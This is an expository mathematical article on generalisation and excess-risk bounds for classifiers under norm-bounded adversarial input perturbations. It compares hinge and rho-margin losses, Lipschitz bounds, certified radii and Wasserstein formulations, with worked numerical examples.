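# Generalisation bounds for classifiers under adversarial attack: the hinge loss, the ρ-margin loss and the role of the attack radius

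## Risk under attack, margins and what excess risk is measured against

A classifier maps an input, such as a photograph, to a label. An adversarial attack changes the input slightly so that the classifier returns the wrong label. Studies from 2013 onwards showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make otherwise accurate image classifiers fail, and later studies found the same weakness in traffic-sign recognition, speaker recognition and the classification of text by sentiment. The usual defence is adversarial training, which fits the classifier to the worst version of each training example that an adversary could produce, rather than to the original example. A classifier that withstands attacks on its training examples may still not withstand them on new inputs. Generalisation bounds are theorems that limit how much worse it can do on new inputs.

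### Scores, margins and the attack set

An input $x$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Pairs $(x,y)$ come from an unknown distribution $P$, and the training sample is $n$ independent draws from it. The classifier computes a real number $f(x)$, the score, and predicts its sign. The product $y f(x)$ is the margin, and a positive margin means a correct prediction. For example, a score of 3 gives a margin of 3 if the label is $+1$ and $-3$ if it is $-1$.

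Mohri et al. (2018), in *Foundations of machine learning*, call this quantity the confidence margin to distinguish it from the geometric margin, which is the distance from an input to the decision boundary. Doubling $f$ doubles every confidence margin but does not move the decision boundary. A large confidence margin therefore means little without knowing how large the scores can get, which is why margin bounds include a limit on the size of the weights.

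An adversary may replace $x$ by any point of the attack set

$$B_\varepsilon(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|\le \varepsilon\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the attack radius. The norm matters a good deal. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which the adversary may shift every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ at once. The Euclidean length of such a shift can reach $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, which for a small colour image of 3,072 numbers is about $55\varepsilon$. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, use the Euclidean norm instead, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 describes a far weaker adversary in their setting than in that of Yin and colleagues.

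In all this work the training sample is clean. The learner fits $f$, and the adversary chooses $x'$ after seeing the fitted classifier.

### Risk with and without an attack

The 0-1 loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the ordinary classification risk $R(f)$, and the expected value of its maximum over the attack set is the adversarial classification risk $R_\varepsilon(f)$:

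$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf 1\{y f(x)\le 0\},\qquad R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}\sup_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\mathbf 1\{y f(x')\le 0\}.$$

A score of exactly zero counts as an error here, though papers differ on this convention. An input adds to $R_\varepsilon(f)$ if the classifier gets it wrong, or if the classifier gets it right but gives the other label to some point within distance $\varepsilon$. Hence $R_\varepsilon(f)$ equals $R(f)$ plus the probability that the classifier is correct but an attack can change its prediction, so it is never smaller than $R(f)$.

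Training does not minimise either quantity directly. The 0-1 loss is flat wherever it has a derivative, so, as Frank (2025) explains in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, gradient methods have nothing to follow. Nor is a direct search practical: Mohri, in *Foundations of Machine Learning Support Vector Machines*, notes that finding the hyperplane with the fewest training errors is an NP-complete problem. Practitioners minimise a surrogate loss instead, a function $\phi$ of the margin $t$ that is easier to handle. Two of them recur throughout the theory:

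$$\phi_{\text{hinge}}(t)=\max(0,\,1-t),\qquad \phi_\rho(t)=\min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\,1-t/\rho)\bigr).$$

The second is the ρ-margin loss, and $\rho>0$ is the margin it demands before it charges nothing.

| Margin $t$ | 0-1 loss | Hinge loss | ρ-margin loss, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

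Both losses lie on or above the 0-1 loss at every margin, so a small average surrogate loss guarantees few errors. The hinge loss keeps growing as the margin falls. It is convex, so training with a linear score is a convex problem. The ρ-margin loss never exceeds 1, which makes it non-convex but much easier to control statistically. For $\rho<1$ it is also closer to the 0-1 loss than the hinge loss is. However, a small ρ makes the loss steep. Its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to a change in input, is $1/\rho$, compared with 1 for the hinge loss.

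Under attack the surrogate risk becomes

$$R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(f)=\mathbb{E}\sup_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\phi\bigl(y f(x')\bigr)=\mathbb{E}\,\phi\Bigl(\inf_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)} y f(x')\Bigr).$$

The second equality holds because both losses are continuous and never increase with the margin, so the worst loss occurs at the smallest margin. This smallest margin is the adversarial margin, and for a linear score $w\cdot x$ it equals the ordinary margin minus $\varepsilon$ times a norm of $w$. The ordering of the losses does not determine whether driving $R_{\phi,\varepsilon}$ to its minimum also drives $R_\varepsilon$ to its minimum, a property called adversarial consistency.

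### Adversarial training and the generalisation gap

Adversarial training replaces the expectation by an average over the sample and minimises over a class $\mathcal F$ of score functions, for example all networks of a given architecture:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{x_i'\in B_\varepsilon(x_i)}\phi\bigl(y_i f(x_i')\bigr).$$

The adversary solves the inner maximisation and the learner solves the outer minimisation. For deep networks, the inner problem is hard even by itself. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, note that even checking whether a given model is robust at a given input is NP-hard. The theoretical definitions use the exact maximum, but practical methods approximate it with a few gradient steps on the input, so the loss they find is at or below the true worst case.

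The robust generalisation gap, a term used in *Bridging the Gap* (2024), is the adversarial risk on the population minus the adversarial risk on the sample. It can be large. In 2018 Yin and colleagues gave the example of a residual network, a kind of deep image classifier, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy under attack was about 96% on the training images and 47% on the test images. That is a gap of 0.49 in 0-1 loss, well above the gap for the same kind of network without an attack, and it prompted much of the theory that followed.

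### Random signs and the ordinary margin bound

A gap opens when the class $\mathcal F$ is rich enough to fit accidents of the sample. Rademacher complexity quantifies this by asking how well the class can fit pure noise. Attach to each training input a random sign $\sigma_i$, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and compute

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Bigl[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\Bigr].$$

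Suppose the sample has two inputs on the real line, both equal to 1, and the class contains the scores $f(x)=wx$ with $|w|\le1$. Half the time the two random signs agree, so $w=1$ or $w=-1$ matches both and the supremum is 1. The other half of the time the signs differ, so the two terms cancel for every $w$ and the supremum is 0. The complexity is therefore 0.5. With four inputs at 1 it falls to 0.375, because four random signs rarely all agree. A class with a single function has complexity 0. A class that can produce every pattern of $+1$ and $-1$ on the sample has complexity 1 at any sample size, and a perfect fit from such a class gives no information about new data.

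Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general risk bounds in terms of this quantity. The version that matters for margins appears in the textbook by Mohri et al. Fix $\rho>0$ before seeing the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ satisfies

$$R(f)\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\rho\bigl(y_i f(x_i)\bigr)+\frac{2}{\rho}\,\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

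For any class of functions with values between 0 and 1, the population mean exceeds the sample mean by at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the class plus the last term above. The proof applies this to the functions $\phi_\rho(yf(x))$, which stay in that range because $\phi_\rho$ is capped at 1; the uncapped hinge loss would need a separate limit on the scores. Talagrand's contraction lemma then bounds the complexity of these functions by that of the functions $yf(x)$ multiplied by $1/\rho$, the Lipschitz constant of $\phi_\rho$. The labels can be dropped because $\sigma_i y_i$ has the same distribution as $\sigma_i$. Finally, the 0-1 loss never exceeds $\phi_\rho$, so a bound on the margin risk is also a bound on the classification risk.

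For linear scores with Euclidean norms $\|w\|\le1$ and $\|x\|\le1$, the complexity is at most $1/\sqrt n$, whatever the dimension $d$. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is about 0.04. The complexity term is also 0.04 at $\rho=0.5$, but at $\rho=0.05$ it is 0.4 and the bound is nearly useless. A larger $\rho$ reduces this term but increases the first, because more training points fall short of the margin. Choosing $\rho$ based on the data adds a small extra term and makes the constant larger.

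The uniform bound and the contraction lemma still apply when the adversarial margin replaces the ordinary margin. However, the labels no longer drop out, because the adversary pushes the score down when $y=+1$ and up when $y=-1$. We therefore have to bound the Rademacher complexity of the adversarial margins themselves. Awasthi and colleagues focus on this quantity, and most work on generalisation under attack bounds either it or the complexity of the worst-case losses for a particular class of functions.

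### Four benchmarks for excess risk

A small generalisation gap means only that a classifier performs about as well on new data as on the training sample. A classifier with an adversarial risk of 0.4 on both has no gap, but whether 0.4 is good depends on what was achievable. Adversarial excess risk accounts for this by subtracting a benchmark from the adversarial risk, and the literature uses at least four benchmarks. To state them, let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ has label $+1$.

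- The best function in the trained class, $\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}R_\varepsilon(f)$. Excess over it reflects the finite sample and any failure to find the minimum, and ignores whatever the class cannot express. As Zhang and colleagues report, Dohmatob's 2024 bounds for linear classifiers take the best linear classifier under attack as their reference.
- The best function in a smooth class, usually a Hölder class, whose smoothness $\beta$ limits how abruptly its members or their derivatives can change. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, train networks but compare them with the best function in the Hölder class or the network class, whichever has the lower risk. Their excess therefore includes an approximation error, the cost of imitating a smooth function with a network of limited size.
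- The adversarial Bayes risk, $R_\varepsilon^*=\inf_f R_\varepsilon(f)$, where $f$ ranges over all (measurable) functions. No classifier of any kind can do better under attack. Liu and colleagues switch to this benchmark when they turn from surrogate losses to classification errors.
- The ordinary Bayes risk, $R^*=\mathbb{E}\min\{\eta(x),1-\eta(x)\}$, the lowest error without an attack. A classifier reaches it by predicting $+1$ wherever $\eta(x)\ge1/2$. Zhang and colleagues subtract this value from a risk that does include the attack.

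For the 0-1 loss, the ordinary Bayes risk is the lowest of the four benchmarks. The adversarial Bayes risk is next, and the two class benchmarks are at least as high as that.

A two-point example shows how much $R^*$ and $R^*_\varepsilon$ can differ. Let 60% of inputs sit at $x=0$ with label $-1$ and 40% at $x=1$ with label $+1$, and let the attack radius be 0.6. Without an attack, a classifier can label both points correctly, so $R^*=0$. With one, the adversary can move any input to 0.5. If the classifier predicts $+1$ there, it misclassifies all the inputs from 0, and if it predicts $-1$, it misclassifies all those from 1. Its error is therefore at least 40% in either case, so $R^*_\varepsilon$ is at least 0.4.

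Consider the score $f(x)=x-0.7$. An attack can move inputs at 0 only as far as 0.6, which is still on the correct side, but it can push inputs at 1 across the boundary, so the adversarial risk is 0.4. This classifier makes no errors without an attack and as few as possible under attack. Its excess adversarial risk is zero when measured against the adversarial Bayes risk, but 0.4 when measured against the ordinary Bayes risk.

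The score $f(x)=x-0.5$ also makes no ordinary errors, but an attack can move both kinds of input across its boundary, so its adversarial risk is 1. If a learner can choose only among the scores $a(x-0.5)$ with $a>0$, the lowest adversarial risk it can achieve is 1, because all these scores share the same boundary.

| Benchmark | Value | Excess of $x-0.5$ | Excess of $x-0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the trained class $a(x-0.5)$ | 1 | 0 | not in the class |
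| Best in a smooth class | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Adversarial Bayes risk | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ordinary Bayes risk | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The smooth class matches the adversarial Bayes risk of 0.4 here because it contains the constant score $-1$, which has the same adversarial risk. The score $x-0.5$ is optimal by the first line of the table, but it fails on every input under attack and so is as bad as possible by the last line.

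Excess risk depends on the loss as well as the benchmark. At the contested point 0.5, a score $s$ between $-1$ and $1$ has an adversarial hinge risk of at least $0.6(1+s)+0.4(1-s)$, which is smallest at $s=-1$. The lowest adversarial hinge risk in the example is therefore 0.8, twice the lowest adversarial classification risk. A bound on excess hinge risk does not give a bound on excess errors without a further argument.

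Zhang and colleagues give the identity that connects the two Bayes benchmarks:

$$R_\varepsilon(f)-R^*=\bigl\{R_\varepsilon(f)-R_\varepsilon^*\bigr\}+\bigl\{R_\varepsilon^*-R^*\bigr\}.$$

For the score $x-0.5$, the decomposition is $1=0.6+0.4$. A better learner or a larger sample can reduce the 0.6 but not the 0.4, which depends only on the distribution and the attack radius. A bound on the excess over the ordinary Bayes risk may therefore contain a term in $\varepsilon$ that stays constant as $n$ grows, while a bound on the excess over the adversarial Bayes risk may go to zero at the same fixed $\varepsilon$. The second bound is not necessarily the stronger result.

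Published rates therefore can't safely be compared by their exponents. Even rates measured against the same benchmark may not be comparable. According to Zhang and colleagues, Xing and colleagues (2021) also measure against the ordinary Bayes risk, but their adversary chooses its perturbation without regard to the fitted classifier, which is a weaker attack than the worst case. Where the attack and the loss agree, an upper bound on the excess over the ordinary Bayes risk is also an upper bound on the excess over the adversarial Bayes risk, since the latter excess is never larger. Converting a bound in the other direction requires knowing $R_\varepsilon^*-R^*$, or at least how fast it grows with $\varepsilon$.

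## What an attack does to a Lipschitz margin loss

An attack raises a fixed classifier's surrogate risk by an amount that depends on how far it can lower the margin and how steeply the loss rises as the margin falls. For a linear score, both have exact formulas. For other scores, a Lipschitz constant gives an upper bound.

### The worst loss is the loss at the smallest margin

Fix an example $(x,y)$ and write $m_\varepsilon(x,y)=\inf_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}y f(x')$ for its adversarial margin. If the loss $\phi$ never increases with the margin, then

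$$\sup_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\phi\bigl(y f(x')\bigr)=\phi\bigl(m_\varepsilon(x,y)\bigr).$$

Every point in the ball has a margin of at least $m_\varepsilon$. Since $\phi$ never increases, the loss at that point is at most $\phi(m_\varepsilon)$, so the left side cannot exceed the right. For the reverse inequality, if $f$ is continuous, then some point in the ball has a margin of exactly $m_\varepsilon$, because the ball is closed and bounded, and the loss there is $\phi(m_\varepsilon)$. If $f$ is not continuous, the ball still contains points whose margins come arbitrarily close to $m_\varepsilon$, and the continuity of $\phi$ gives the same conclusion.

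The identity can fail when neither kind of continuity holds. Let $y=+1$ and $f(x)=|x|$, except that $f(0)=1$. Near 0 the margins are all positive but come arbitrarily close to zero, so $m_\varepsilon(0,+1)=0$. The 0-1 loss at this margin is 1, even though $f$ classifies every point in the ball correctly. The hinge and ρ-margin losses are continuous, so the identity does not fail for them in this way.

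Awasthi and colleagues credit the identity to Yin and colleagues. *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* (Khim and Loh, 2019) uses it to replace $f$ by a transformed score $\Psi f(x,y)=y\,m_\varepsilon(x,y)$. The ordinary margin of $\Psi f$ is the adversarial margin of $f$, so the adversarial risk of $f$ is the ordinary risk of $\Psi f$, which can be bounded with the usual tools of learning theory. With more than two classes, the ordinary risk of the transformed score is only an upper bound on the adversarial risk. Khim and Loh transform the score of each class separately, which in effect lets the adversary use a different perturbation for each class, and there may be no single perturbation that is worst for all of them.

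### Linear scores

Let $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and write the attacked input as $x+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$. Its margin is $y f(x)+y\,w\cdot\delta$, so the adversary only has to make $y\,w\cdot\delta$ as small as possible. The dual norm of $w$ is the largest value that $w\cdot u$ takes over vectors $u$ with $\|u\|\le1$. Since the ball is symmetric, the smallest value of $y\,w\cdot\delta$ is $-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ for either label, and therefore

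$$m_\varepsilon(x,y)=y f(x)-\varepsilon\|w\|_*.$$

The reduction is the same at every input. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack the dual norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute weights, because the adversary can shift each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. For an $\ell_1$ attack, which limits the total change across all coordinates, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, because the adversary does best to put the whole change on the coordinate with that weight.

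Take $w=(0.5,-0.3,0.2)$, $b=0$, $x=(1,0,1)$ and $y=+1$. The margin is $0.5+0.2=0.7$, and $\|w\|_1=1$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack with $\varepsilon=0.3$, the worst input is $(0.7,0.3,0.7)$. Its margin is $0.35-0.09+0.14=0.4$, which matches the formula's value of $0.7-0.3\times 1$.

| Attack radius ε | Adversarial margin | Hinge loss | ρ-margin loss, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
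| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 1 |

The hinge loss rises from the start because the ordinary margin is already below 1. The ρ-margin loss stays at zero until the adversarial margin drops below 0.5, then rises twice as fast as the hinge loss until it reaches 1. A Euclidean attack of radius 0.3 would lower the margin less, to about 0.52, because the Euclidean length of $w$ is about 0.62. The ρ-margin loss would still be zero.

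The gap between the two attacks can grow with the dimension. If all $d$ weights have the same size and $w$ has Euclidean length 1, then $\|w\|_1=\sqrt d$, which is about 55 for a small colour image. Shifting every number in such an image by 0.02 can then cancel a margin of 1.

For a nonlinear score, the usual shortcut is to approximate the loss as linear near $x$. The Fast Gradient Sign Method uses the gradient to shift each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases this linear approximation. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) describes the risks that such methods compute as Taylor approximations to the adversarial risk. On a linear score with the hinge loss, the method finds the exact worst case as long as the ordinary margin is below 1, but on a network it may miss the worst case.

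### A bound for any Lipschitz score

A network rarely has an exact formula for its adversarial margin. Let $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ be the Lipschitz constant of $f$ in the norm of the attack. Liu and colleagues prove the following for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and the same argument works in any norm:

$$R_\phi(f)\ \le\ R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(f)\ \le\ R_\phi(f)+\mathrm{Lip}(\phi)\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\varepsilon,$$

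where $R_\phi$ is the surrogate risk without an attack. The lower bound holds because the adversary may leave $x$ where it is. For the upper bound, take any $x'$ in the ball. Its score differs from $f(x)$ by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\varepsilon$, and so does its margin, because multiplying by $y=\pm1$ does not change the size of a difference. The loss can then differ by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(\phi)$ times as much. This holds for every $x'$ and hence for the worst one, and averaging over $(x,y)$ gives the result.

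For a linear score, $\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\|w\|_*$. In the example, the upper bound on the hinge loss at $\varepsilon=0.3$ is $0.3+1\times1\times0.3=0.6$, which equals the true loss. For the ρ-margin loss with $\rho=0.5$, whose Lipschitz constant is 2, the bound is also 0.6, but the true loss is 0.2. The bound is loose here because it applies the loss's steepest slope to the whole fall in margin, whereas the loss stays at zero until the margin drops below $\rho$.

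This matters more over a whole sample. Suppose the same weights give four training inputs the margins 2, 1.5, 0.7 and −0.2.

| Ordinary margin | Margin at ε = 0.3 | Hinge loss, without and with attack | ρ-margin loss, without and with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0 and 0.2 |
| −0.2 | −0.5 | 1.2 and 1.5 | 1 and 1 |
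| Average | | 0.375 and 0.525 | 0.25 and 0.3 |

The Lipschitz bound on the average loss under attack is 0.675 for the hinge loss and 0.85 for the ρ-margin loss. The second figure is nearly three times the actual average. Two of the four inputs have margins so large that the attack raises neither loss, and the ρ-margin loss is already at its cap on the input with a negative margin.

Khim and Loh tighten the hinge bound for linear scores by adding $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ only for the fraction of examples with a positive hinge loss under attack. Here that fraction is one half, and the bound $0.375+0.5\times0.3=0.525$ is exact. In general it is only an upper bound, because the attack raises the loss by less than $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ on an input whose ordinary margin is just above 1. If a good robust classifier exists, few examples have a positive hinge loss under attack, so this bound is much tighter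 than adding the term for every example.

For networks, the bound can also be loose because $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ measures the steepest part of the function anywhere in its domain, which may be far from the data. It is also hard to compute exactly. Liu and colleagues bound it by the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices, and train only networks whose product stays below a fixed limit. This product can be much larger than $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$. For example, a network that computes $\max(0,x)-\max(0,x)$ is constant, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but its product of norms is 2.

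The same inequality certifies individual predictions. If $y f(x)>\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\varepsilon$, every point in the ball has a positive margin, so no attack within the radius succeeds. A user who does not know the label can check whether $|f(x)|>\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\varepsilon$. If so, no attack within the radius can change the prediction, though the prediction may still be wrong. In the example the certified radius is $0.7/1=0.7$, which is also the radius at which the adversarial margin reaches zero. The certified radius is always exact for a linear score, but for a network the test may fail to certify inputs that are safe.

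A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a classifier robust. If the weights in the example are multiplied by 0.01, an attack with $\varepsilon=0.8$ raises the hinge loss only from 0.993 to 1.001, but it still changes the prediction. The certified radius is still 0.7 because the score and its Lipschitz constant shrink by the same factor. The two-sided bound has no counterpart for the 0-1 loss, which jumps at zero and so has no finite Lipschitz constant.

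### The hinge loss under attack and support vector machines

For a linear score, the hinge loss under attack is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1-y(w\cdot x+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\bigr).$$

This loss is convex in $w$ and $b$, because the hinge loss is convex in the weights at any fixed $x'$ and the maximum of any number of convex functions, even infinitely many, is convex. Khim and Loh therefore propose minimising its sum over the training sample directly, which is tractable. With a deep network, the score is not linear in the weights, and the loss is not convex even without an attack.

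The ρ-margin loss is not convex, even for linear scores. In the example at $\varepsilon=0.3$, the weights $-w$, $0$ and $w$ have ρ-margin losses of 1, 1 and 0.2. If the loss were convex, its value at the midpoint would be at most the average of the values at the two ends, which is 0.6. The hinge losses at the same weights are 2, 1 and 0.6, and the middle value is below the average of 1.3, which is consistent with convexity. Convexity makes the minimum easier to find, but the minimiser of a convex loss under attack may still make many errors under attack.

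The formula looks much like a support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimises the total hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved an exact equivalence, but for a different adversary. Theirs has a single budget $c$ for the whole sample and may divide it among the $n$ training inputs as it likes. If no linear classifier gets every training example right, then

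$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\phi_{\text{hinge}}\bigl(y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\bigr)=c\|w\|_*+\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_{\text{hinge}}\bigl(y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\bigr).$$

The hinge loss has a slope of at most 1, so a total movement of $c$ cannot raise the total loss by more than $c\|w\|_*$. If no linear classifier separates the sample, the adversary can always achieve this increase, because at least one training example is on the wrong side of the boundary, where the hinge loss has its full slope, and moving that example by the full $c$ is enough. If some linear classifier does separate the sample, $c\|w\|_*$ is still an upper bound on the increase.

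An adversary who can move each input by up to $\varepsilon$ moves the $n$ inputs by at most $n\varepsilon$ in total, so a shared budget of $c=n\varepsilon$ allows all the same attacks and more. The worst average hinge loss under the shared budget is the ordinary average plus $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, which is the upper end of the two-sided Lipschitz bound. In the sample of four, the shared budget is 1.2. Using it all on the misclassified input raises that input's loss from 1.2 to 2.4 and the average loss to 0.675, which equals the Lipschitz upper bound. Training a support vector machine with penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ therefore guards against a stronger adversary than adversarial training at radius $\varepsilon$ does.

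Xu and colleagues call separate budgets overly conservative, which seems to contradict this, but they compare a shared budget of $c$ with letting each input move by $c$, which multiplies the possible total by $n$. They also study a disturbance that corrupts the training data, and they note that when it behaves like neutral noise, a support vector machine often does better than a classifier built for the worst case at every point. An attacker who can alter each test image separately does not behave like neutral noise, and separate budgets are the right model for that case.

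### The ρ-margin loss under attack

Once an attack has caused an input to be misclassified, each further unit of $\varepsilon$ adds $\|w\|_*$ to its hinge loss, so a few badly misclassified inputs can account for most of the average loss. The ρ-margin loss is capped at 1, so each input counts for at most one error. But the capped loss is flat where the adversarial margin is negative, so inputs in that region contribute no gradient during training.

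The cap also ties the ρ-margin loss closely to error counts. Since the loss is 1 for every error and 0 from a margin of ρ upwards, a continuous score satisfies

$$R_\varepsilon(f)\ \le\ R_{\phi_\rho,\varepsilon}(f)\ \le\ \mathbb P\bigl(m_\varepsilon(x,y)<\rho\bigr).$$

The left side is the adversarial classification risk. The right side is the proportion of examples whose adversarial margin is less than ρ, including those the classifier still gets right under attack. For the sample of four, the two sides are 0.25 and 0.5, and the ρ-margin loss of 0.3 lies between them. The adversarial hinge risk has the same lower bound but no upper bound of this kind, because a single example can make it arbitrarily large.

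For a linear score, the upper count is the error under a larger attack. The condition $m_\varepsilon<\rho$ means that $y f(x)$ is less than $(\varepsilon+\rho/\|w\|_*)\|w\|_*$, so an attack with radius $\varepsilon+\rho/\|w\|_*$ would succeed. Requiring a margin of ρ is therefore equivalent to training against that larger attack. In the example, $\rho/\|w\|_*$ is 0.5, so the ρ-margin loss at radius 0.3 lies between the error at radius 0.3 and the error at radius 0.8. The input with margin 0.7 is classified correctly under the first attack but not the second, and its loss is 0.2 because its margin under the first attack is positive but less than ρ.

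### Attacks as shifts of the data distribution

So far the adversary has moved one input at a time. It is also possible to describe the attack as a change to the whole distribution of the data. The distance this needs is the ∞-Wasserstein distance,

$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\|x-x'\|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing draws $x$ from $P$ with draws $x'$ from $Q$, and the essential supremum is the largest distance after discarding events of probability zero. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives the informal version: $Q$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $P$ if moving each point by at most $\varepsilon$ can turn $P$ into $Q$.

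Let $\Gamma_\varepsilon$ contain every distribution $Q$ that has the same proportion of each label as $P$ and whose inputs, for each label separately, lie within ∞-Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the original ones. The labels need separate treatment because the adversary knows them and pushes the two classes in different directions, but cannot change them. Liu and colleagues prove that

$$R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(f)=\sup_{Q\in\Gamma_\varepsilon}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\phi\bigl(y f(x)\bigr)$$

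when the loss and $f$ are continuous and the inputs, including attacked ones, stay in a bounded region. In one direction, they send each example to a worst point in its ball. The result is a distribution in $\Gamma_\varepsilon$ whose ordinary risk is the adversarial risk of $f$. In the other direction, any $Q$ in $\Gamma_\varepsilon$ comes with a pairing in which no input moves further than $\varepsilon$, so the loss at the new input is at most the worst loss in the ball.

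A bound on adversarial risk is therefore also a guarantee against drift in the data, provided that no input moves further than $\varepsilon$ and the labels stay the same. If only 1% of the inputs move a long way, the ∞-Wasserstein distance is large even though the average movement is small. The 1-Wasserstein distance measures that average instead, but guarding against all shifts within $\varepsilon$ in that distance means guarding against a stronger adversary, much like the shared-budget adversary of Xu and colleagues. Khim and Loh report that for linear classifiers this approach gives essentially the penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ on every example, and they consider it conservative when a good robust classifier exists.

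The construction in the first direction has a technical problem, because it must choose a worst point for every example so that the chosen points still have a well-defined distribution. Even the adversarial risk may be undefined, because it is the expected value of a supremum over uncountably many points. Probability theory normally assigns probabilities to Borel sets, the sets that countable operations can build from open sets. Pydi and Jog (2022) show in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that for any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a Borel set such that the points from which an attack of radius $\varepsilon$ can reach it do not form a Borel set. If a classifier gives the label $+1$ on such a set, the probability that an attack can push an input labelled $-1$ into it is undefined in the usual framework.

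One solution is to count every point at distance at most $\varepsilon$ from the closure of the set. This always gives a closed set, but it can include points from which no attack reaches the original set. For the interval $(0,1)$, it includes the point $-\varepsilon$, from which an attack can reach 0 but nothing inside the interval. Pydi and Jog show that the set of these extra points has probability zero when the inputs of each class have a density. Their more general solution is to enlarge the family of sets that have probabilities. The adversarial classification risk is then well defined for every Borel decision region, and it equals the worst risk over ∞-Wasserstein shifts.

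The conditions for other losses depend on how much freedom the adversary has. In Pydi and Jog's comparison, the weakest adversary follows a fixed rule that sends each labelled input to one new place. A stronger one may choose the new place at random, and the strongest may pick any distribution in $\Gamma_\varepsilon$. The pointwise risk equals the risk under the worst distribution shift for every Borel-measurable loss. To show that all the adversaries are equally strong, so that randomness gives no advantage, Pydi and Jog assume that the loss is upper semi-continuous in the input, meaning that its value at a point is never below the limit of its values nearby. The hinge and ρ-margin losses of a network with continuous activations meet this condition, so it doesn't exclude the classifiers people train. But the adversarial Bayes risk is defined over all measurable classifiers, including some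 whose losses are not upper semi-continuous.

The distribution view gives a stronger result for that benchmark. Pydi and Jog prove that, in Euclidean space, the adversarial Bayes risk equals the highest ordinary Bayes risk over the distributions in $\Gamma_\varepsilon$. So the learner does no worse by choosing a classifier before the adversary moves than by choosing it afterwards. In the earlier two-point example, the worst shift moves both classes to 0.5, and the ordinary Bayes risk of the shifted data is 0.4, the same as the adversarial Bayes risk. According to *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023), Frank and Niles-Weed proved a similar theorem for surrogate risks.

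## Margin bounds for linear classifiers under attack

For linear classifiers, short formulas give the complexity of the adversarial margins to within a factor of about 2.4. They show that an attack usually adds far less to the generalisation gap than to the training loss. The amount it adds to the gap depends on which norm limits the attack and which limits the weights.

### The robust margin bound

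Let $\widetilde{\mathcal F}$ be the class of adversarial margins, meaning the functions $(x,y)\mapsto m_\varepsilon(x,y)$ for all $f$ in $\mathcal F$, and fix $\rho>0$ before seeing the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ satisfies

$$R_\varepsilon(f)\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\rho\bigl(m_\varepsilon(x_i,y_i)\bigr)+\frac2\rho\,\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\widetilde{\mathcal F})+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

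This is the ordinary margin bound with adversarial margins substituted. Awasthi and colleagues call it a robust margin bound. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) divides the proof of such bounds into concentration, symmetrisation and a reduction to Rademacher complexity, and the same steps work under attack.

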